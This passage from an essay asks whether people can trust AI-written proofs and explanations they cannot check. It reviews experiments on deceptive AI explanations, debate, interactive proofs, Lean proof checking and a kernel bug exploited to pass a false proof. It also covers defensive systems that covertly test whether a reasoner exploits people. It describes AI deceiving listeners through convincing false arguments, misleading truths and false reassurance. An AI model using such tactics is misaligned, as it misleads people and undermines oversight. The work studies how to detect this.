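Giving reasons should help listeners, because they can look for faults in a bad explanation. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 1,192 participants at the MIT Media Lab. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise the rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

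A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. The explanations gave people something to find fault with, but on average made them more likely to be fooled. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Those who thought they knew a lot about a false headline believed it more after reading a deceptive explanation.

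Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because falsehoods are more novel or emotional. Another possibility is that honest explanations often matched what people already thought, which left less to change. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

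More encouragingly, deceptive explanations did less to raise belief in false headlines when they were logically invalid. But MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the findings on headlines, describes the invalid explanations as unrelated to the headline. An irrelevant explanation is much easier to notice than a bad step on page 300 of a proof.

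People may be able to reject terrible arguments without being able to rank the rest. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), a study of advice on everyday moral dilemmas, found that good reasons made an AI's recommendation no more persuasive than no reasons. Obviously absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that in political conversations, persuaders changed people's minds more when they made more factual claims, and that accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well. Listeners were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The AI made an average of about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A very long proof might impress Ada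 in the same way, whether or not its steps are correct.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had nineteen students judge whether an AI's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct, some with the AI's working and some without. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% with it. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, which doesn't show that the working did any harm but gives no sign that it helped. The students could mostly judge these problems for themselves.

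To test more models, Zhu and colleagues used other AI systems as judges. The most accurate models' explanations tended to be among the least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because those models' wrong answers were harder to catch. Training models on people's preferences between responses seemed to have a similar effect, perhaps because it made wrong answers more fluent. If this pattern continues, a better reasoner will make fewer mistakes, but Ada will catch a smaller share of them.

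#### Hearing both sides

In all these experiments, the listener heard from only one persuader. Irving and colleagues' conjecture is about two persuaders, and the evidence for it is somewhat better. Carro and colleagues had 507 people judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", that few of them would have known about. When a single AI argued for one answer, people's accuracy hardly changed, from 51% to 49%. When two copies of the same AI argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%.

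The people who read a debate began below 50%, worse than guessing, so they had more room to improve. Even so, they finished nine points ahead of the others. It seems people may need someone to point out what is wrong with a falsehood before they can recognize the truth.

The effect didn't extend reliably to AI judges. Carro and colleagues also put AI judges on small panels after giving them either a true or a false general belief about the topic. In three-judge panels made up of copies of one model, a judge who was alone in its answer gave it up 26% of the time when the answer was right and 18% of the time when it was wrong. The pattern reversed when panels mixed different models. The judges were mostly giving in to the majority, so the result is better evidence about conformity than about how convincing lies are.

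Part of the apparent advantage of truth could be an advantage of sincerity. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters persuade better when they argue for what they believe. This might help Ada against a lying reasoner, but not against one that sincerely believed its flawed proof of Q.

When Ada can't check a proof, a second reasoner could point to the bad line in the proof of Q. It could also claim to have found a bad line in the proof of P. Either way, Ada would have to judge a dispute about one line instead of 60,000 pages, which is much easier if she can understand the line.

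### Questions that no human can settle

Like the earlier experiment on considered judgements, these studies could measure an advantage for truth only on questions with known answers. The advantage shrank as the listeners knew less, but this doesn't show that it would vanish for P. The students who discussed physics with GPT-4.5 heard informal arguments in a conversation that lasted about a minute. A proof has much stricter rules, and a reasoner has to break at least one of them to prove a falsehood. We don't know whether the length of the proof would make the broken rule easier to hide, or whether readers would sense that something was wrong.

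Most of these experiments also assigned the AI a side, so they measured how well it could argue for falsehoods but not how often it would do so without being assigned to. Ada needs to know both, because an AI that could fool her every time but never tried to would still be a good source.

A better experiment would use mathematics that the researchers can check but the participants cannot. The researchers could start with 200 advanced statements, half of them true, that a proof assistant has proved or disproved. One AI model would write the most convincing proof it could of each statement, so every proof of a false statement would contain an error. The readers would range from people with only school mathematics to professional mathematicians working in other fields. Each would rate how likely a statement was to be true before and after reading its proof, and nobody would learn the answers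 until the end. For comparison, some readers would see only the model's assurance that the statement was true, which would help separate the effect of the proof from the effect of trust in the model.

The important result would be how the ratio of the two conviction rates changed from the most expert readers to the least. Suppose the professionals accepted 90% of the valid proofs and 30% of the flawed ones, and the beginners accepted 80% of both. The ratio would be 3 for the professionals and 1 for the beginners. It would then be hard to believe that Ada could do better with P, which would support the strict standard. But if the beginners accepted 80% of the valid proofs and only 40% of the flawed ones, they must be able to detect some signs of a flawed proof without being able to check it. Being convinced would then raise a beginner's probability from 0.5 to 0.67. That would reassure Ada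 somewhat, but it wouldn't come close to justifying 0.98.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between conviction rates of 60% and 50%, such an experiment would need nearly 400 readings of each kind of proof at each level of expertise. Researchers could repeat it with stronger models and the same kinds of reader to see whether the ratio fell as the models improved. In another condition, they could let the model choose whether to argue for a statement or its negation, and reward it only for convincing people, to see how often it chose the true one when truth itself earned no reward.

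Even then, the results might not apply to P. A beginner who can't follow an advanced proof may still recognise signs of a good one, because she learned mathematics from books by people who could tell good proofs from bad. Nobody has been able to write such a book about proofs that no human can follow.

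## Whether checking with help changes the answer

The experiments so far tested people who could only read or listen to an argument. Ada would be much safer with a test that true statements nearly always pass and false ones nearly always fail, even if she can't follow the argument. Such tests exist for some questions, and a reasoner's skill at persuasion doesn't help its statements pass them.

### A test with two balls

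Suppose Ada is colour-blind, and the reasoner tells her that two balls that look identical to her are different colours. Behind her back, she either swaps them or doesn't, depending on a coin toss the reasoner can't see. Then she shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The reasoner will always be right if it can see the colours, but it can only guess if the balls are identical.

A guesser has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of being right in all 20 rounds. If Ada started at 0.5, she should now be almost certain that the balls differ. Six rounds would have taken her past 0.98.

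She still can't see the difference between the balls, but she understands exactly why she should believe there is one, which isn't true of P. She doesn't need to know the reasoner's track record, because the figure of one in a million comes from her own coin and is the same for a liar as for an honest expert. She does have to rule out ordinary cheating, since a mirror behind her or a scratch on one ball would let the reasoner pass even if both balls were red.

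In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a general theory of such exchanges, which they called interactive proofs. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who can toss coins but do only a modest amount of calculation. An honest prover must be able to convince her of a true statement nearly every time. No prover, whatever its strategy, may have more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one, and repeating the exchange makes that chance smaller. The three researchers also asked how much the verifier learns besides the truth of the statement, which in Ada's case is nothing, not even which ball is red.

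The same trick works for some mathematical statements. Suppose P is the claim that two networks, each made of 100 points joined by lines, have different structures, meaning that no renaming of the points would turn one into the other. A proof of P might be very long. But Ada can secretly choose one of the networks at random, shuffle the names of its points, and ask the reasoner which network she started with. If the networks had the same structure, nobody could do better than guess.

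Interactive proofs cover far more than networks. According to *the future of mathematics* (2020), a blog post about the proof assistant Lean, a single prover is enough for every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

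Related methods could help people check long proofs. Spot checks on a 60,000-page proof would probably miss a single bad page, but computer scientists know how to rewrite a formal proof so that any error affects a large part of the new version. If each random check has an even chance of exposing a flawed proof, 20 checks will all miss the flaw about once in a million times.

All these methods require a statement precise enough for Ada to set questions that a cheat can't answer reliably. An explanation of why a fishery collapsed isn't that precise, so she can't test it by tossing coins. The nearest equivalent might be to hold back half of the catch records and ask the reasoner to predict them from its explanation. But she couldn't calculate a cheat's chance of succeeding, and a reasoner that predicted the catches well might still be wrong about the cause.

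### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematicians had a version of Ada's problem long before AI. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result. Mathematicians mostly trust referees and one another instead. A proof assistant reduces the need for that trust by checking every line, though people have formalised only a small share of published proofs.

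In Lean, the user writes a statement in a formal language and then proves it, usually with commands called tactics that fill in the routine steps. As Lean's reference manual explains, each tactic has to produce a proof in Lean's basic language for the kernel, a small program that only checks proofs. A faulty tactic may therefore fail to prove something, but it shouldn't be able to make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

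A successful check establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in use. The two blue ticks that the editor shows beside a finished theorem don't guarantee this. According to Lean's manual, they appear even if the theorem depends on another whose author typed "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. Users can find such gaps with a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem. For the strictest check, someone trustworthy writes the statement separately, and a program called comparator rebuilds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

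Even then, people have to decide whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. This is easy to misstate in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement.

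That mistake would show up when someone tried to prove the statement. The opposite mistake is more dangerous for Ada, because a statement that is accidentally too weak may have a valid proof. If the code covered only *n* = 3, a case mathematicians proved long ago, Lean would accept the proof, and Ada might think it had confirmed the whole theorem.

A Lean expert can usually see whether a statement is right, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom recently used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof spans tens of thousands of pages. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its formal statement means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases. The author thinks the best evidence for the statement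 is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is evidence because a slip in a definition could easily have made the theorem false, as with Fermat, and then Axiom could not have proved it.

### The AI-written proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean versions of many of the proofs, with more to follow. According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, though other counts are lower.

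The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the code makes a difference, because a single error caused all three withdrawals and more than half of the released manuscripts had no code.

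There is better evidence that formal checking finds mistakes readers miss. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reports that Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalising the classification. The column also describes Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. He announced it in 2013, and it grew to more than 500 pages as he fixed problems. It passed a formal check in November 2026.

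But a paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main theorem. OpenAI's release had code for 290 theorems, and Xena found about 38 for which the code didn't state the main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena said that people still hadn't tested the statements systematically, but that there was no reason to expect failures.

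Suppose Ada hears only that a paper proving P "comes with Lean code", and she would otherwise give P a credence of 0.5. If such code proves the main theorem 87% of the time and tells her nothing the rest of the time, her credence should be

0.87 + 0.13 × 0.5 = 0.935

She can be almost certain once someone has confirmed that the code proves the right statement.

A lack of code is evidence too. Suppose half of all proofs like this one are valid, 45% of the valid ones come with code, and none of the flawed ones do. The chance that a proof without code is valid is then

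(0.5 × 0.55) / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5) ≈ 0.35

As formalisation gets easier, a lack of code will become stronger evidence against a proof. In September, Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By 9 November, according to Quanta Magazine, they could do it in 30 hours. If 95% of valid proofs came with code, a proof without it would have only about a 5% chance of being valid.

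OpenAI's next release included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. The conjecture implies, roughly, that waves can't stay very sharply focused for long. OpenAI's model found the proof on 18 October, a Lean version followed the next day, and the company published both on the 26th. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says the company has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. If P were this conjecture, Ada could rely on the Lean check for its truth, but she would have to wait for the experts to explain why it was true.

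### Questioning the reasoner

Lean can't check an explanation of why a fishery collapsed. But Ada could still ask whether a day's research would change her mind, which is the question from *Truthful AI*, or whether an impartial auditor would think the reasoner's last statement misleading.

Suppose the reasoner tells Ada that the fishery collapsed after the water warmed. This is true, but the reasoner leaves out that boats had been catching three times the legal limit. If she asks whether a day's research would change her mind, the reasoner must either say yes or say something false. *Truthful AI* calls asking such questions "truthfulness amplification", because it lets a system that only avoids falsehoods protect people from misleading truths as well.

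Unlike someone reading an advertisement, Ada can talk to the reasoner, but Tarsney's other doubts about this method still apply. The reasoner might discourage the right questions by building trust it doesn't deserve, or she might not think of them. It might also answer misleadingly. For example, it could truthfully reply that most people who have looked into the fishery blame the warming, and she might not notice that it hadn't answered her question.

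The value of a reassuring answer depends on how often the reasoner would admit to misleading her. Suppose one in five of its explanations is misleading. If it would admit this 90% of the time, a reassuring answer reduces the risk that she has been misled from 20% to about 2%. If it would admit it only half the time, the risk is still 11%. A reasoner that misleads people on purpose is also the least likely to admit it.

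Ada can test the reasoner's honesty by doing the day's research on a few topics, chosen at random after it has answered so that it can't know in advance which answers she will check. If it predicts that a day's reading would leave her 0.55 confident in P, she can also do that reading and see whether it was right. A correct prediction would be some evidence that the reasoner is honest with her, but wouldn't settle whether P is true.

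With a proof, asking whether the reasoner doubts any of the steps would be more useful. If the reasoner knew its proof of Q was flawed, it would have to lie outright to hide the flaw. But if it had made an honest mistake, it would sincerely answer no.

### Asking another system

Tarsney's defensive systems, AI programs that add context to what other systems produce, would help people who don't think to ask. He wants them to comment on individual statements and to look for patterns, such as a company or campaign that regularly publishes misleading material. He cites a 2022 study in which language models found flaws in summaries, including some that people had written to mislead.

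Tarsney thinks a defensive system might cope even with a reasoner more capable than itself, partly because people could give it advantages. They could let it see how the reasoner works while telling the reasoner as little as possible about the defensive system. The defensive system could also stage thousands of conversations with the reasoner and erase the reasoner's memory after each. In Tarsney's example, it pretends to be a naive or corruptible military officer to see whether the reasoner tries to exploit the officer.

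Researchers could test Ada's reasoner in a similar way, by posing as listeners who can't check anything and asking for proofs that they can in fact check with a proof assistant. If the reasoner didn't recognise the test, the results would help show whether it is honest only when people can catch it.

With the proofs themselves, a defensive system is more helpful when it finds a fault than when it doesn't. It can show Ada a bad line in the proof of Q, and she may be able to judge that line herself, but if it finds no fault in the proof of P, it has nothing to show her. Suppose it catches 95% of flawed proofs and never objects to a valid one. When it reports no fault, the chance that the proof is valid should rise from 0.5 to about 0.95, but Ada would have to take the 95% catch rate on trust.

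She would also need to know who trained the system. Tarsney considers several arrangements, from legally required defensive systems run by regulators to free browser plug-ins from charities. He would support a compulsory system only with very strong assurances that its training was politically neutral, and someone would have to check the trainers to provide those assurances.

### Checking the checker

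Proof assistants can be wrong too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which the proof assistant Lean accepted. The conjecture says that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians believe it is true. Kumar's disproof was invalid because it exploited a fault in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which any statement would follow. The developers released a fix within about an hour of the report.

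A second checker is the obvious precaution, but it can fail too. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents an independent version of the kernel, argues that outside checkers are necessary for confidence in Lean. But according to Lean's release note (2026), the July fault worked even against comparator. Another checker, nanoda, didn't have that fault but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both faults.

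If two checkers each accept one flawed proof in a thousand, and their failures are independent, one flawed proof in a million will get past both. That figure does not apply when a reasoner searches for a proof that will fool them both.

Adding more checkers doesn't remove the need for trust. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists what the user of an outside checker still has to trust: that Lean's logic is sound, that the checker's developers implemented it properly, and that the compiler translated their code correctly. Ada may also have to trust whoever ran the check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines of code, the author's own computer ran out of memory. The author then checked the proof on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

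The regress rules out certainty for Ada, but she can still be justifiably confident. A kernel applies the same few rules to every line of a proof, so its record on proofs that people can read is a good guide to how it will do on proofs that they can't. The main exception is a proof designed to exploit a fault in the kernel. A defensive system, like the reasoner, may succeed with easy explanations but fail with hard ones. If it is a copy of the reasoner's model, it may also miss the reasoner's mistakes.

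### How help changes the verdicts

Help can change whether the persuasion counts as deception under Tarsney's definition, either by changing the credence Ada would endorse if she were better informed or by changing what she actually believes. A proof assistant can change the credence she would endorse. An honest answer about a day's research mainly changes what she actually believes, since it contains no new evidence about P but may make her less confident.

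The table assumes that an argument takes Ada from 0.5 to 0.98, that without help she would endorse 0.6, and that nobody has adopted any of the five replies that keep the definition. It also assumes that the better-informed Ada can see the result of any check.

| Help | Version 1: valid proof, good record | Version 2: valid proof, no record | Version 3: flawed proof of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
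| Interactive proof | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive, because the reasoner would fail the test |
| Lean check of the right statement | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive, because the proof would fail the check |
| Lean code whose statement nobody has examined | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive, if the code proves something else and Ada can't tell |
| Asking about a day's research | Not deceptive if the answer brings Ada down to 0.7 or below | The same, but she has less reason to believe the answer | The same if the reasoner answers truthfully, but deceptive if it falsely reassures her |
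| Reliable defensive system | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive, unless the system misses the flaw |

Interactive proofs fit the definition awkwardly. Tarsney's available information consists mainly of records, but a video of Ada's game with the balls would prove nothing to her friend Ben, because Ada and the reasoner could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. The game is evidence for the better-informed person only if she played it herself. The definition only requires that someone present her with information, which may not include playing the game.

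The verdict can also change after the conversation is over. Suppose OpenAI had shown Ada its proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, before the Lean version existed. If a better-informed Ada would then have endorsed a confidence of only 0.6, the proof was deceptive. By the 26th, when the Lean code was public, the same proof would not have been deceptive. A defender of the definition can reply that new evidence often changes what people should believe, but it would be odd for the reasoner's honesty on the 18th to depend on when the code came out.
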